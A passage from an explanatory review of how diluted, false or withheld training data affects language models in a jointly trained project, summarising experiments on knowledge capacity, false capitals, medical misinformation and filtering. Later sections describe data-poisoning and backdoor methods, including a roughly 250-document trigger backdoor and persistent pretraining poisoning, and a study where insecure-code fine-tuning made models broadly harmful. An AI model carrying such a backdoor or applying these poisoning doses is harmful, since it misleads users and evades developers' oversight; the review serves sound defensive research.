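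More training did not steadily improve the results. Models switched between judging what was true and judging what sounded true, sometimes from one checkpoint to the next, while their scores on ordinary benchmarks stayed stable. In a related test, the answers to the example sums ran 1, 2, 3, and the model had to solve the next sum instead of continuing the sequence. A 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy on this test fell from 81% to 0% and returned to 81.7% within about 40 billion tokens of training.

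The choice of training data could influence these swings. In a small follow-up on the sums test, Wen and colleagues continued training from one checkpoint on selected parts of the original data, and could keep the model either solving the sums or copying the sequence. They added no false documents, so the experiment doesn't show what a contributor's errors would do. It does mean that two versions of a joint model could differ sharply on such a test because of the order of their training data or the point at which training stopped.

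## Small models trained on diluted knowledge

Useless training text can also reduce a model's knowledge, even if none of it is false, by taking up training time and some of the model's limited capacity to store facts.

### Useful biographies among junk

Much of the research on this problem builds on experiments with made-up people. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) gave each person a random birth date, birth city, university, degree subject and employer, plus a place of work that followed from the employer. A program used templates to turn these details into sentences, so the same person could appear a thousand times in different wording. Because the details are random, a model can't infer them and has to store them.

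Stored knowledge can then be counted in bits. There are 67,200 possible birth dates, so each one holds log₂(67,200), or about 16, bits. A model that gives the right date a probability of 50% is counted as knowing about 15 of those bits. A whole biography, excluding the name, holds about 47.6 bits. Allen-Zhu and Li divided the total bits a model had learned by its number of parameters. Their models stored about 2 bits per parameter if each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit if it appeared 100 times.

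They then diluted the training data. One eighth of the tokens came from the useful biographies and seven eighths from biographies of 100 million other people, so many that each appeared roughly once, if at all. Training ran eight times longer so that the useful facts still appeared 100 times each, but the models stored 20 times less of that information.

Repeating the useful facts more often reduced the loss of stored knowledge to a factor of 3 at 300 appearances, 1.5 at 600 and 1.3 at 1,000. These factors understate the harm because they compare every diluted model with an undiluted one trained on each fact only 100 times. Undiluted models store twice as much after 1,000 appearances as after 100, so at equal repetition the junk still reduced storage by a factor of about 2.6. The diluted run with 1,000 appearances also took 80 times as long as the undiluted run with 100, which is too long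 for any joint project.

The models learned almost nothing about the junk people, so the junk did its damage mainly by slowing the learning of useful facts, not by filling the model with useless ones. When the junk repeated the same 1,000 people, it did no harm.

Later work supports the idea of a fixed capacity. According to *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), the total that a model memorises levels off near its capacity, and a larger dataset only divides that total among more documents. Ye, Feldman and Talwar (2026), in *Cram Less to Fit More*, add that models don't reach their capacity when the training data contains more facts than they can hold, especially if a few facts are very common and most are rare. They removed some of the training data to limit the number of facts and even out their frequencies. A 110-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia then memorised 1.3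 times as many facts, matching a model ten times larger trained on the full dataset. So the problem also exists in real text, but the factor of 1.3 is much smaller than 20.

### Labelling the source

Allen-Zhu and Li put the same special token at the start of every useful biography, with no explanation of what it meant. This reduced the 20-fold loss to a twofold one. With 300 appearances per fact, the diluted models matched undiluted models trained with 100.

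The label probably works because the useful and junk biographies are otherwise so alike. Each junk biography pushes the parameters towards facts about someone who is unlikely to come up again, which disturbs what the model has stored about the useful people. With a label, the model can learn to store specific facts when the label is present and to make only a vague guess when it isn't.

The obvious label for a real web page is its address. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) reports that labeling pages with their addresses makes training more efficient, and that random strings work just as well if each one always stands for the same address. The label therefore only has to group documents by source. A joint project knows who supplied each document, so it could label each collection with a meaningless code. This would help less if a member mixed useful and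 useless documents in one collection, because they would share a code.

The gains are smaller and less reliable on real text than on biographies. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens of educational web pages. A model trained with each page's web address matched the unlabelled model's average score on nine benchmarks after 60 billion tokens, but only when the prompt included five worked examples. Without examples, the labelled model scored 46.9% and the unlabelled one 46.7%. Labels giving a page's topic or a quality score didn't help, and adding quality scores to the addresses removed the gain.

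*When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) offers the explanation, based on artificial languages, that models trained with labels become worse at inferring the kind of text from a short prompt. People often ask short questions, so a joint project would have to test its labels on those. Neither study repeated the test on data that was seven-eighths junk, so the large gain on biographies may still hold at that dilution.

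### A threshold in the mixture share

Dilution can do its damage suddenly. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) trained models of 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters on similar biographies mixed with ordinary educational web pages, varying the biographies' share of the mix. They then gave the models the start of a sentence, such as "Gracie Tessa Howell's birthplace is", and counted only exact matches as correct.

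The table shows the average of three runs for 70-million-parameter models, each trained on 32 billion tokens that included biographies of 320,000 people. Guessing would score about 0.4%. The middle column restates the share as the amount of web text for a fixed amount of biography text.

| Biographies' mixture share | Web tokens for every 45 biography tokens | Accuracy on the biographies |
|---|---|---|
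| 45% | 55 | 58.1% |
| 40% | 68 | 40.4% |
| 35% | 84 | 27.5% |
| 30% | 105 | 7.3% |
| 25% | 135 | 0.8% |
| 20% | 180 | 0.4% |

Suppose the biographies are one member's field, and a project pools whatever its members send. The field starts with 45 of every 100 tokens. For every 100 tokens in the pool, another member then adds 50 tokens of good text on other subjects, which lowers the field's share to 45 of 150, or 30%. A training run of the same length now includes a third less text about the field, but the model's accuracy falls from 58.1% to 7.3%, a drop of 2.87 in log odds. Another 30 tokens would lower the share to 25% and leave the model barely better than guessing.

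General benchmarks wouldn't reveal this. In a set of runs with 410-million-parameter models, the average score on five general tests was 57.4% with no biographies and 55.3% when biographies made up 30% of the data. Diluting the field's data might therefore slightly raise the model's general scores.

Longer training did not make up for the dilution. Gu and colleagues kept biographies at 20% of the training data and trained a 70-million-parameter model on 512 billion tokens. Its accuracy stayed near zero even though each biography appeared about 3,000 times, whereas models trained with a 45% share had learned most of the facts after about 450 appearances. As the share fell, the training needed to reach a given accuracy grew exponentially or faster.

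Model size also has a threshold. With the share held constant, small models learned almost nothing, but above a certain size, accuracy jumped to more than 60%. The same pattern appeared when models had to calculate the slope of a line or pick the largest of 30 numbers. The models had seen only a tiny fraction of the possible problems, so they were learning a method. Dilution can evidently keep a model from learning skills as well as facts.

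### Why the loss is so sudden

Gu and colleagues explain the threshold by treating the model's capacity as a budget. Training lowers the average loss over all tokens, so each bit of capacity goes wherever it lowers that average most. Let r be the biographies' mixture share and p the frequency of each fact within the biographies. Storing one more bit about a fact then lowers the overall loss by r × p. Spending the bit on web text lowers it by (1 − r) × g, where g is the improvement in predicting web text. The facts are worth storing only if

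r × p > (1 − r) × g

Accuracy jumps because all the facts in this experiment are equally common, so they become worth storing at the same point. A larger model has already learned the most useful patterns in web text, so g is smaller and a lower share is enough.

The argument also predicts how fast the threshold falls as models grow. The loss on web text shrinks with model capacity M roughly as 1/M^α, so g shrinks as 1/M^(α+1), and so does the minimum frequency a fact needs. Gu and colleagues estimated α at 0.283 from the loss on web text, which predicts an exponent of 1.283. They then trained models on 10,000 biographies of varying frequency and measured the frequency at which accuracy dropped below 80%. The measured exponent was 1.152. By that figure, a model ten times larger can learn facts about 14 times rarer.

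Shares of 25% or 45% therefore don't carry over to a frontier model, which would have a far lower threshold. Facts in a real field also appear at very different frequencies, and each would cross the threshold separately. Gu and colleagues expect the jump to be less visible in such data. They did find the same general pattern in public models when they used Wikipedia page views as a rough measure of how often a fact appears. Within a model family, larger models could answer questions about more obscure subjects.

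In a large joint model, then, dilution would mostly threaten rare facts, because common ones tend to appear in other members' data too. The theory in *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (2026) similarly assumes that fields share their basic knowledge and differ in their specialised knowledge. A toxicology benchmark of textbook questions could therefore miss the damage completely.

Dong (2026) offers a rival explanation for such thresholds in *The Kinetics of Training*. Dong argues that a skill appears only when several parts of the model happen to line up at once, and that this almost never happens if too little of the training text rewards the skill. Dong mixed passages of repeated tokens into ordinary text. The skill these passages teach appeared in all 10 runs above a certain concentration and in none of the 12 runs below it.

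In Dong's experiments, models that trained too long without the relevant text lost the ability to learn the skill later, while their loss on ordinary text kept falling smoothly. If that holds for larger models, delivering good data late could leave a gap that no loss curve would show. But Dong studied simple mechanisms in models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, and Gu and colleagues mostly studied facts, so both explanations could be right. Either explanation would fit the finding that required training time grows exponentially.

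### Fewer facts, or shorter ones

Facts below the threshold need to appear more often, and Gu and colleagues found two ways to do this without giving the field a larger share. One is to remove some of the facts. A 410-million-parameter model reached 0.4% accuracy when biographies of 1.28 million people made up 20% of its training data. When they kept a random half of the people, each remaining biography appeared twice as often and accuracy rose to 37.5%.

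The limit was sharp. The model scored 39.8% with 720,000 people and 1.2% with 800,000. Adding 11% more people, all with accurate biographies, eliminated nearly all of the model's knowledge of the others. Most of these runs were done only once, so the exact limit is uncertain.

This weakens a sudden regression as evidence of sabotage, because an honest archive could cause one by sending slightly more material than last year. For the same reason, in this unusual case, a member that withheld a random half of its data could improve the model, although the withheld facts would still be missing.

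The other remedy is to shorten the facts. Gu and colleagues took biographies from Wikipedia, reduced each to a line giving the name, birth date and occupation, and added these lines to the full text while keeping the total share of the training data at 10%. When the short lines amounted to a tenth of the original text, the model learned four times as many facts, and when they amounted to 30%, it learned 20 times as many. General benchmark scores stayed about the same. This looks like the better choice for a joint project because it discards nothing, but someone has to decide which facts to shorten.

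### Why random noise does less harm

Gibberish is not necessarily more damaging than true biographies. Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data*, trained 124-million-parameter models on web text mixed with sequences of random tokens, like the garbled pages that crawlers sometimes collect. When 20% of the data was noise, the loss on clean text rose by only about 1%. With 5% noise it rose by 0.2%, and the gap was even smaller when they compared models that had seen the same amount of clean text.

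The paper's explanation is that gibberish never looks like real text, so what the model learns to predict after random tokens has little effect on what it predicts after an English sentence. Gibberish also contains hardly anything to learn, and the models' loss on it fell very slowly. Junk biographies are different because they look exactly like the useful ones.

This also explains why the random tokens in Peng and Jin's experiment were so much more harmful. They replaced the correct continuations of real sentences, so the model could not separate them from the text it needed to learn.

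| Added text | Share of training data | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Biographies of 100 million other people (Allen-Zhu and Li) | 87.5% | 20 times less useful knowledge stored at 100 appearances |
| Biographies of the same 1,000 people (Allen-Zhu and Li) | 87.5% | No loss |
| Random tokens (Ru and colleagues) | 20% | Loss on clean text about 1% higher |

The comparison is not entirely fair, because Ru and colleagues used much less junk and measured average loss, which depends mostly on common patterns. They didn't test whether their models had forgotten rare facts.

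Low loss can also be misleading. In a further run, the researchers drew the noise from a narrow band of the vocabulary, which made it easier to predict. The model's loss on clean text was lower than with ordinary random noise, but its average score on four text-classification tests was 69.8%, compared with 71.2% for the clean model. The gap disappeared with a slightly more complex classifier, so it is weak evidence of lasting damage.

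These results suggest that a joint project needs to do more than remove gibberish and duplicates, which are easy to detect and were fairly harmless in these experiments. The more harmful data was varied, well written and useless, and a reviewer has to know the field to recognise it.

### Who sets the mixture

In the worked example above, a member could push another field below the threshold because the project pooled everything it received. Developers don't normally pool data this way. *Repetition Mismatch* (2026) tested different shares, usually in steps of five percentage points, and enforced the one with the lowest loss in every batch of training text. *MergeMix* (2026) describes choosing a mixture with an 8-billion-parameter model and applying it to a 16-billion-parameter one, where it did better than a mixture tuned by hand. If a joint project's staff set the shares like this, a member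 can't change them by sending more data.

Fixing each field's share of the training tokens does not prevent dilution within a field. If toxicology gets 0.5% of the tokens and its main supplier doubles its collection by adding trivial material, the useful documents are repeated about half as often. This is why the 800,000 biographies did worse than the 720,000, even though both had a 20% share.

Staff can also get the shares wrong without any sabotage. Gu and colleagues warn that a small model's results on a narrow field may be a poor guide to a larger model's. A small test model might learn nothing from a good toxicology collection at any practical share, and the staff could reasonably conclude that the collection was worthless and cut it.

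## False documents added to existing models

The small models described so far had learned little that could contradict an error. Several research groups have come closer to the conditions of a joint model by using false text to train models that already gave the right answer, or by mixing a little false text into billions of tokens of ordinary web text. The damage they found depended heavily on whether they asked about the false fact directly, gave the model a task that relied on it, or ran a general benchmark.

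### False capitals and a matched control

In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) continued training eight public models of 0.5 to 48 billion parameters on statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin". They also trained a control for each model on the same statements in the same order, but with the true capitals.

For the two smallest models, Tian and Rizoiu added 1,000 false statements about each of 11 countries to training data that already had 465 true ones. The false statements made up about 35% of all tokens. One member could supply that large a share only within a narrow field.

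The researchers first tested the fact directly by comparing the probabilities each model gave the true and false capitals as the ending of a simple sentence. The false capital was more probable 95.8% to 100% of the time. With 500 false statements per country, only slightly more than the 465 true ones, it was more probable 54.5% of the time in the two smallest models. This fits Krestnikov's results with a coherent error, where models also tended to favor the more common answer.

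They then used a game, Guess the Capital, to see whether the false fact affected decisions. A board shows eight cities, including the true and the false capital. The model doesn't see the board. It answers seven true-or-false questions, each asking whether a country's capital is one of four named cities. A program then uses a fixed rule to pick the city that best fits the answers, so its choice changes only if the model's answers change. The questions overlap enough that a single wrong answer doesn't alter the result. Random picks would be right 12.5% of the time.

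The table gives averages over five training runs. The matched control's result is before the arrow, and the result for the model trained on false documents is after it. The last column is calculated from those averages.

| Model | False capital wins direct question | False capital chosen in game | True capital chosen in game | Fall in log odds of a true choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100.0% | 6.9% → 21.3% | 56.5% → 34.4% | 0.91 |
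| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100.0% | 1.6% → 5.6% | 88.7% → 85.1% | 0.32 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 97.2% | 1.8% → 4.9% | 91.4% → 87.6% | 0.41 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 96.4% | 2.4% → 6.8% | 84.7% → 79.2% | 0.37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.4% | 1.1% → 2.8% | 95.8% → 88.4% | 1.10 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98.6% | 3.1% → 13.4% | 88.1% → 61.7% | 1.52 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6% | 0.3% → 2.7% | 99.4% → 96.1% | 1.91 |
| Kimi-Linear-48B | 95.8% | 2.6% → 6.4% | 84.2% → 78.9% | 0.35 |

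Training on the false fact raised the rate of false choices by 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points and lowered accuracy by 3.3 to 26.4 points. Answers to the direct question therefore greatly overstated how often the models would act on the falsehood. This is partly because the game corrects single errors, but the false fact also had less influence once the question was indirect. On a single question that separated the two capitals, the smallest model's answer favored the false one on 42.4% of boards, compared with 27% to 29% for truthfully trained models.

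Qwen3.5-9B had the smallest fall in percentage points (3.3) but the largest in log odds. Its error rate rose more than sixfold, from 0.6% to 3.9%. Its results varied a lot between runs, so the exact size of the increase is uncertain.

Gemma's accuracy fell by 26.4 points, but its choices of the false capital rose by only 10.3 points, so many of the lost decisions went elsewhere. If some answers fit Paris and others fit Berlin, the program may pick a third city. An investigator who searched only for the planted answer would miss much of the damage, because it would look like ordinary incompetence.

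### What a correct answer can hide

The models sometimes passed the direct test of a fact but still made worse decisions based on it. With 500 false statements per country, the two smallest models each preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases. In the 0.5-billion-parameter model, those 15 cases accounted for 26 of the 63 boards on which the choice moved from the true capital to the false one. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, they accounted for 12 of 18. Two truthfully trained models differed in this way on only about 3 and 1.5 boards.

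The smaller model barely passed. In these cases, the true capital's average lead fell from 18.4 to 0.15 natural-log units per token. A project could detect this kind of decline by recording the probabilities as well as whether each answer was right.

Whether a model used a false fact also depended on how the question was worded. One model, which had learned that the capital of France is London, answered "the euro" when asked only for the currency used in France's capital, but answered "London" and then "the pound" when it had to name the capital first. Across 231 questions of this kind, three models gave the false city's currency or continent 63 times when they had to name the capital first, and once when asked for the answer alone. Models that write out their reasoning may therefore be more likely to use a false fact that would not show up in a short answer.

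Tian and Rizoiu also tested a smaller proportion of real misinformation. During the Australian bushfires of 2019–20, Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. Police had in fact taken legal action against 183 people for various offences, and had charged 24 of them with deliberately lighting fires. The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on data that included 100 passages from such posts, which made up 1.76% of the training tokens.

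In 15 of 36 answers, the model then claimed that there had been arson arrests, compared with 3 after training on corrected posts and 1 after training on neutral text. Only 7 of those 15 answers gave the figure 183. In a follow-up, training on passages with the right number but the phrase "arrests for arson" still produced the false story in 58.3% of answers. Training on passages with the wrong number and accurate legal wording never produced it. A joint project that checked the figures in a member's documents against a trusted table would have accepted the passages with the right number.

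### Correcting the fact

More training on unrelated text did not remove the false capitals. After 2,048 further training steps on geography statements that left out the affected countries, models began their answers with the false city on 146 of 165 prompts, up from 121. Adding good data on other subjects may therefore do little to repair a specific error.

Training on the true statements restored the facts, but the models still did badly in the game. In one experiment, Tian and Rizoiu replaced every true statement about the affected countries with a false one, then trained the models on the true statements for 2,048 steps. Afterwards, the models preferred the true capital in at least 96.4% of direct comparisons, but their average accuracy in the game was 10.8%, slightly worse than picking at random. Matched controls given the same correction scored 88.4%.

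The falsely trained models had scored between 81.1% and 93.5% in the game before the correction, so the correction itself caused their poor decisions. They picked the false capital on only 25 of 825 boards. They answered "true" about half the time whether or not that was right, which suggests they could no longer answer this type of question.

This result comes from three runs of one 1.5-billion-parameter model. When the false statements had been added to the true ones instead of replacing them, correction lowered game accuracy only from 88.8% to 82.7%. In similar tests with Llama, the truthful controls also lost much of their accuracy, so Tian and Rizoiu could not attribute the loss to the earlier false training. This evidence is too limited to expect the same collapse in a joint model. Still, a project that corrects a false fact should retest the tasks that depend on it, because the model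 may state the fact correctly and still fail those tasks.

### Where the benchmark loss came from

The evidence a consortium is most likely to have is a general benchmark result. Tian and Rizoiu trained Qwen3.5-9B in one experiment on the false claim that Spain's capital is Beijing, and in another on documents that falsely put the spleen on the right side of the body. Each experiment had a truthful control. They then tested the model on MMLU, which has 14,042 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects.

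| False claim and test format | Before extra training | Truthful control | False training | Change from original model | Difference from control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital, no worked examples | 77.35% | 73.28% | 72.97% | −4.39 points | −0.31 points |
| Capital, five worked examples | 72.07% | 73.24% | 72.08% | +0.01 points | −1.16 points |
| Spleen, no worked examples | 77.35% | 69.56% | 69.35% | −8.01 points | −0.21 points |

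The change from the original model has two parts:

false training − original = (control − original) + (false training − control)

For the capital claim without worked examples, this gives −4.387 = −4.074 − 0.313. The further training itself caused about 93% of the loss, probably by erasing some of what the model had learned earlier. Sampling error could account for the remaining 0.31 points.

In the control, accurate documents lowered the score almost as much as false ones. Without that comparison, a consortium whose score fell by 4.39 points after it added one member's documents might well accuse that member of supplying false ones. The loss is still real, and a contributor could in principle cause it with true but repetitive text. A joint model that mixes all its data from the start should forget less, because its training covers the other subjects throughout.

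Subject scores would have been just as misleading. The original model answered 106 of 135 anatomy questions correctly, and after training on false documents about the spleen it answered 85. The control, trained on accurate documents about the spleen, answered only 84, so an investigator who blamed the false content for the drop would probably have been wrong. Abstract algebra scores also fell by at least 10 points after both kinds of false training, although neither involved algebra.

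Comparing a falsely trained model only with the original can also hide a loss. With five worked examples in the prompt, the model trained on the false capital scored the same as the original but 1.16 points below the truthful control, which had improved. Sampling error would not easily explain this gap.

Matched controls can also give misleading results. When Tian and Rizoiu repeated the capital experiment with different random starting conditions, one truthful control scored only 61.1%, which made training on false documents look 10.4 points better than training on true ones. A project would need several controls to guard against this, which multiplies the cost.

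MMLU was very unlikely to reveal the false claim about the spleen, because only six of its questions mention the organ and only two of those ask where it is. The model trained on the false claim answered both correctly, but it preferred the wrong location in all 12 of the researchers' direct tests.

### Rare facts

Specialist institutions often contribute facts that few other documents mention. Peng, Wu and Chen (2025), in *Swallowing the Poison Pills*, found that such facts are easier to corrupt than well-known ones. They altered one detail in otherwise accurate documents, such as the year the chip company Nvidia was founded, and made the same change every time. They paired ten well-known topics with ten obscure ones in the same field, such as Nvidia with the much smaller Lattice Semiconductor, then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on the altered documents. Fine-tuning means giving a finished model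 further training on a small, specialised dataset.

After 200 altered examples, the share of wrong answers about the changed detail rose by 34.9 percentage points for well-known topics and 53.6 points for obscure ones. Peng and colleagues suggest that a model stores well-known facts in several places and links them to many others, so some of the knowledge remains. Consistent with this, models with around 70 billion parameters were less affected than models with 7 or 8 billion.

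Damage to an obscure fact was also less likely to spread. When errors about Nvidia had risen by about 42 points, errors about its competitor AMD had risen by about 15. For obscure topics, errors about neighbouring subjects rose by less than 7.5 points even when errors about the target had risen by about 65. A tester asking about something else is therefore less likely to come across the problem.

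Repeating one change did more harm than scattering errors, which agrees with the earlier results on coherent errors. When altered examples made up 1% of the fine-tuning text, 200 examples that repeated one change raised the error rate on obscure topics 65.4% more than 200 with random errors in several places.

General benchmark scores changed little after fine-tuning on 250 altered examples about well-known topics. The 8-billion-parameter model's MMLU score fell from 68.3% to 67.1%, and a 70-billion-parameter model's fell from 81.8% to 80.2%. Peng and colleagues compared these scores only with those from before fine-tuning, not with those of models fine-tuned on truthful documents, so fine-tuning itself may explain even these small falls. Fine-tuning alone is less likely to explain the wrong founding dates, since training on accurate documents about Nvidia should not make a model misstate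 when the company was founded.

### False text mixed in from the start

False text has more influence when it is added through fine-tuning, because the model is trained on it last. A joint project, however, would normally mix a member's documents with everyone else's during pre-training, then do post-training.

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that order of events in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*. They trained models of 604 million to 7 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which came from invented conversations. These conversations gave wrong answers to 50 factual comparisons, for example that Mont Blanc is taller than Mount Everest, and favoured one brand in each of 50 product comparisons. After post-training, the models still leaned towards the planted answers more than unaltered models did, without any trigger and even on wordings that were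 not in the training data. One 7-billion-parameter model produced the false claim that Texas is slightly smaller than California, with a made-up area for each state to match.

The researchers found no significant difference on eight general benchmarks. But their models had completed only 5% of a full training run, so they had trained on a much smaller amount of accurate text than a finished model would have.

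A dose of 0.1% is realistic for a joint project, since the minor contributor in the earlier worked example supplied 0.3% of all tokens. But the dose amounted to 100 million tokens for only 100 comparisons, or about a million tokens each. Zhang, Rando and colleagues did not try smaller doses for these false beliefs, so fewer tokens might have been enough.

In medicine, a much smaller amount of false text had a measurable effect. For a 2025 study in *Nature Medicine*, Alber, Yang and colleagues planted false medical information in a popular training dataset, according to *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a summary by the US health agency AHRQ. The false material made up as little as 0.001% of the training data, and the resulting models produced more harmful medical content, according to NYU Langone, the hospital system where the team works. Tian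 and Rizoiu note that the study included models trained without the false material, and that clinicians judged the harm without knowing which model had written each passage.

The review *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* reports that the affected models could still do well on common medical benchmarks, and concludes that developers should also check a model's output against biomedical databases. This check would suit a toxicology project, provided the suspected member didn't supply the database.

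### Insecure code

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes the closest evidence for cyber defence, an experiment in which Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on answers containing code with security flaws. The models then wrote insecure code and also began to give toxic and otherwise harmful answers to general questions. The effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a public model for programming.

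Training on secure code did not cause this, nor did training on insecure code framed as educational. The educational control is especially relevant because good cyber defence data has to include flawed code for the model to learn to recognise it. How a member presents that code may matter more than the amount.

If a member passed off insecure code as good code, training on it might also change the model's general behaviour. Ordinary safety tests could then detect signs such as toxic answers, even without a test for code security. But Betley and colleagues observed this effect after fine-tuning finished models on a narrow dataset. A small share of insecure code in pre-training may not have the same effect, and public code already contains many flaws. For a cyber defence model, the greater concern is an inability to find flaws in other people's code, which is different from a habit of writing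 insecure code.

### The 250-document backdoor

A simple backdoor needs far less data than most of the changes described above. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch on data that included 100, 250 or 500 malicious documents, meant to make the models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size.

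The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens. That was 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, which was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text. This kind of attack therefore depends on the number of documents rather than their share of the data. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with a trigger that made a model switch from English to German, although further training on clean text slowly weakened that backdoor.

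More complicated behaviour seems to require more data. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) describes an attempt to plant a backdoor in a 4-billion-parameter model meant to carry out tasks on its own. Malicious text made up 0.1% of 100 billion tokens, about 240 times as much text as the 250 documents contained. After post-training, the attack succeeded in only 20% to 24% of cases, even with 32 attempts at each. Zhang, Rando and colleagues, also using 0.1% malicious text, failed to create a trigger that made their models comply with harmful requests, because the models could not yet write coherent replies to them.

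None of these studies found a comparable fixed number of documents that removes a broad skill. There probably isn't one, because a simple backdoor is one new behaviour, while a field like toxicology consists of many separate facts and methods. Even at their highest doses, Tian and Rizoiu changed a few chosen facts and left the MMLU score close to that of the truthful control.

The number of false documents needed to corrupt a field one fact at a time would grow with the number of facts. As an illustration, if each fact took 200 documents, as in the experiments of Peng and colleagues, and a field had 10,000 important facts, a contributor would need 2 million documents, or a billion tokens at an average of 500 tokens each. Few outsiders could get that much text into a training set, but it would be only about 3% of the 30 billion tokens that the member in the worked example supplies. The number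 needed could be much higher, because the figure of 200 comes from fine-tuning. If 3% of the member's documents were altered, a specialist would need to read about 100 randomly chosen ones for a 95% chance of seeing an altered one, and would then have to notice that a single detail was wrong.

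## Experiments that withhold a domain's data

The closest experiments to a member withholding good data come from AI safety research. Some developers remove text about building weapons before training, to keep the model from helping anyone build one. This leaves the same kind of gap that a jointly trained model would have if a member withheld its toxicology archive.

### Removing medicine

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical text from a collection of educational web pages and trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on the rest. They chose medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and wanted the models to stay good at biology, the most closely related field.

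The researchers tried two kinds of filter. Document filtering discards every document that a small classifier labels as medical. Token filtering works inside documents. Its strictest form replaces each medical token with a blank marker and keeps the rest of the document.

With either filter, the 1.8-billion-parameter models scored at about chance on two medical tests, one drawn from Indian entrance exams and the other from the US licensing exam. Token filtering slightly lowered their scores in biology and had no effect on other subjects. The token-filtered models often gave fluent but nonsensical answers to questions about common health problems. One described bone cysts as a type of bacteria.

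Exam scores can't fall much below guessing, so Rathi and Radford also expressed the damage as wasted computing power. They measured each filtered model's loss on medical articles, then estimated how much computing an ordinary model would need to reach the same loss. The largest model matched an ordinary model trained with about 1/7,000 as much computing under token filtering, and about 1/30 as much under document filtering. If the document-filtering ratio held for the $6.6 billion training run that Abecassis and colleagues project, the resulting model would have the medical skill of one from a $220 million run.

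The figure of 30 is the better guide to what a member could do, because a member can withhold only its own documents. It can't remove the medical sentences in everyone else's, and the model evidently learns a good deal from those, since removing them too raised the penalty from 30 to 7,000. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model trained on English pages, learned some basic French from phrases quoted in them. Even 30 is probably too high for most members, because the filter was meant to remove all medical documents, whoever wrote them.

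The penalty also grew with model size. Larger models learned more from ordinary text but fell further behind on medicine, so results from small models may understate how much a frontier model would lose.

### Removing hazardous biology

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment in *Deep Ignorance*, using larger models and a narrower subject. They trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without text related to biological threats. Their strictest filter discarded any document containing at least two terms from a list of specialist words. This removed 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.36% in a final stage that used higher-quality text. Other documents replaced them, so both models trained on the same number of tokens and the unfiltered one serves as a matched control.

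The table compares the two on a test of hazardous biology in two formats, and on general benchmarks. The last column is calculated from the scores.

| Test | Unfiltered | Filtered | Fall in log odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology, choosing among four answers | 42.97% | 35.37% | 0.32 |
| Hazardous biology, each answer scored separately | 36.34% | 24.44% | 0.57 |
| MMLU | 44.92% | 43.21% | 0.07 |
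| Average of four general tests, including MMLU | 56.05% | 55.53% | 0.02 |

When the filtered model had to judge each answer to the biology questions separately, it scored no better than guessing, which gets about 25%. When it could compare the four answers, it kept more than half of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing. It may have learned tricks for multiple-choice tests that work without any knowledge of biology. On the original version of the test, always picking the longest answer scores 46%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. If a joint project used a toxicology benchmark with the same flaw, it would miss part of the damage to its model.

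O'Brien and colleagues also tried a more selective filter, in which a classifier checked the documents that contained listed terms and restored those it judged harmless. The hazardous biology scores were almost as low (35.25% and 25.74%), but the general average rose to 57.37%, above the unfiltered model's, so general benchmarks would not have revealed the missing knowledge.

The researchers then tested whether false text would suppress the knowledge further. They had an AI model rewrite the hazardous papers with errors and added the results to the final stage of training. This had no clear benefit over filtering alone. They suspect that the false papers helped the trained model guess by familiarising it with the vocabulary, and that errors introduced one paper at a time did not form a coherent false account. Scattered errors also did less harm than consistent ones in Krestnikov's experiments.

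### The retained fraction

Both filters aimed to remove a whole subject. But if a member withholds the 60% of a field's data that it supplies, the other 40% remains, so the joint project needs to know how the loss depends on the fraction retained. Marosi and Antal (2026) measured this, mainly with chess, in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*.

Marosi and Antal trained models on records of chess games, with one token for each move. On about 7% of boards, the player to move is in check and has to get the king out of danger. The models could read every move, but they were trained to predict only a fraction f of the replies to check. Marosi and Antal measured how much probability a model gave to legal escapes, compared with moves that left the king in danger. They compared models that were equally good at predicting all the other moves, so that any difference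 came from the missing replies. Leaving out the same share of random moves did not affect the models' skill at escaping check.

Their relation is simplest in terms of odds, p/(1−p). A model trained on a fraction f of the replies has odds that lie between those of a model trained on all of them and a model trained on none:

odds(f) = f × odds(1) + (1 − f) × odds(0)

The last term is there because the model learns something about escaping check from the rest of the corpus. Marosi and Antal call this contribution corpus support. Written as t, it is defined by

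t/(1 + t) = odds(0)/odds(1)

Dividing the first equation by odds(1) and taking logarithms gives

change in log odds = ln[(f + t)/(1 + t)]

With all the data, f is 1 and nothing changes. If the model learned nothing from the rest of the corpus, t would be 0 and the odds would shrink in proportion to the data, so keeping 40% of the data would leave 40% of the odds.

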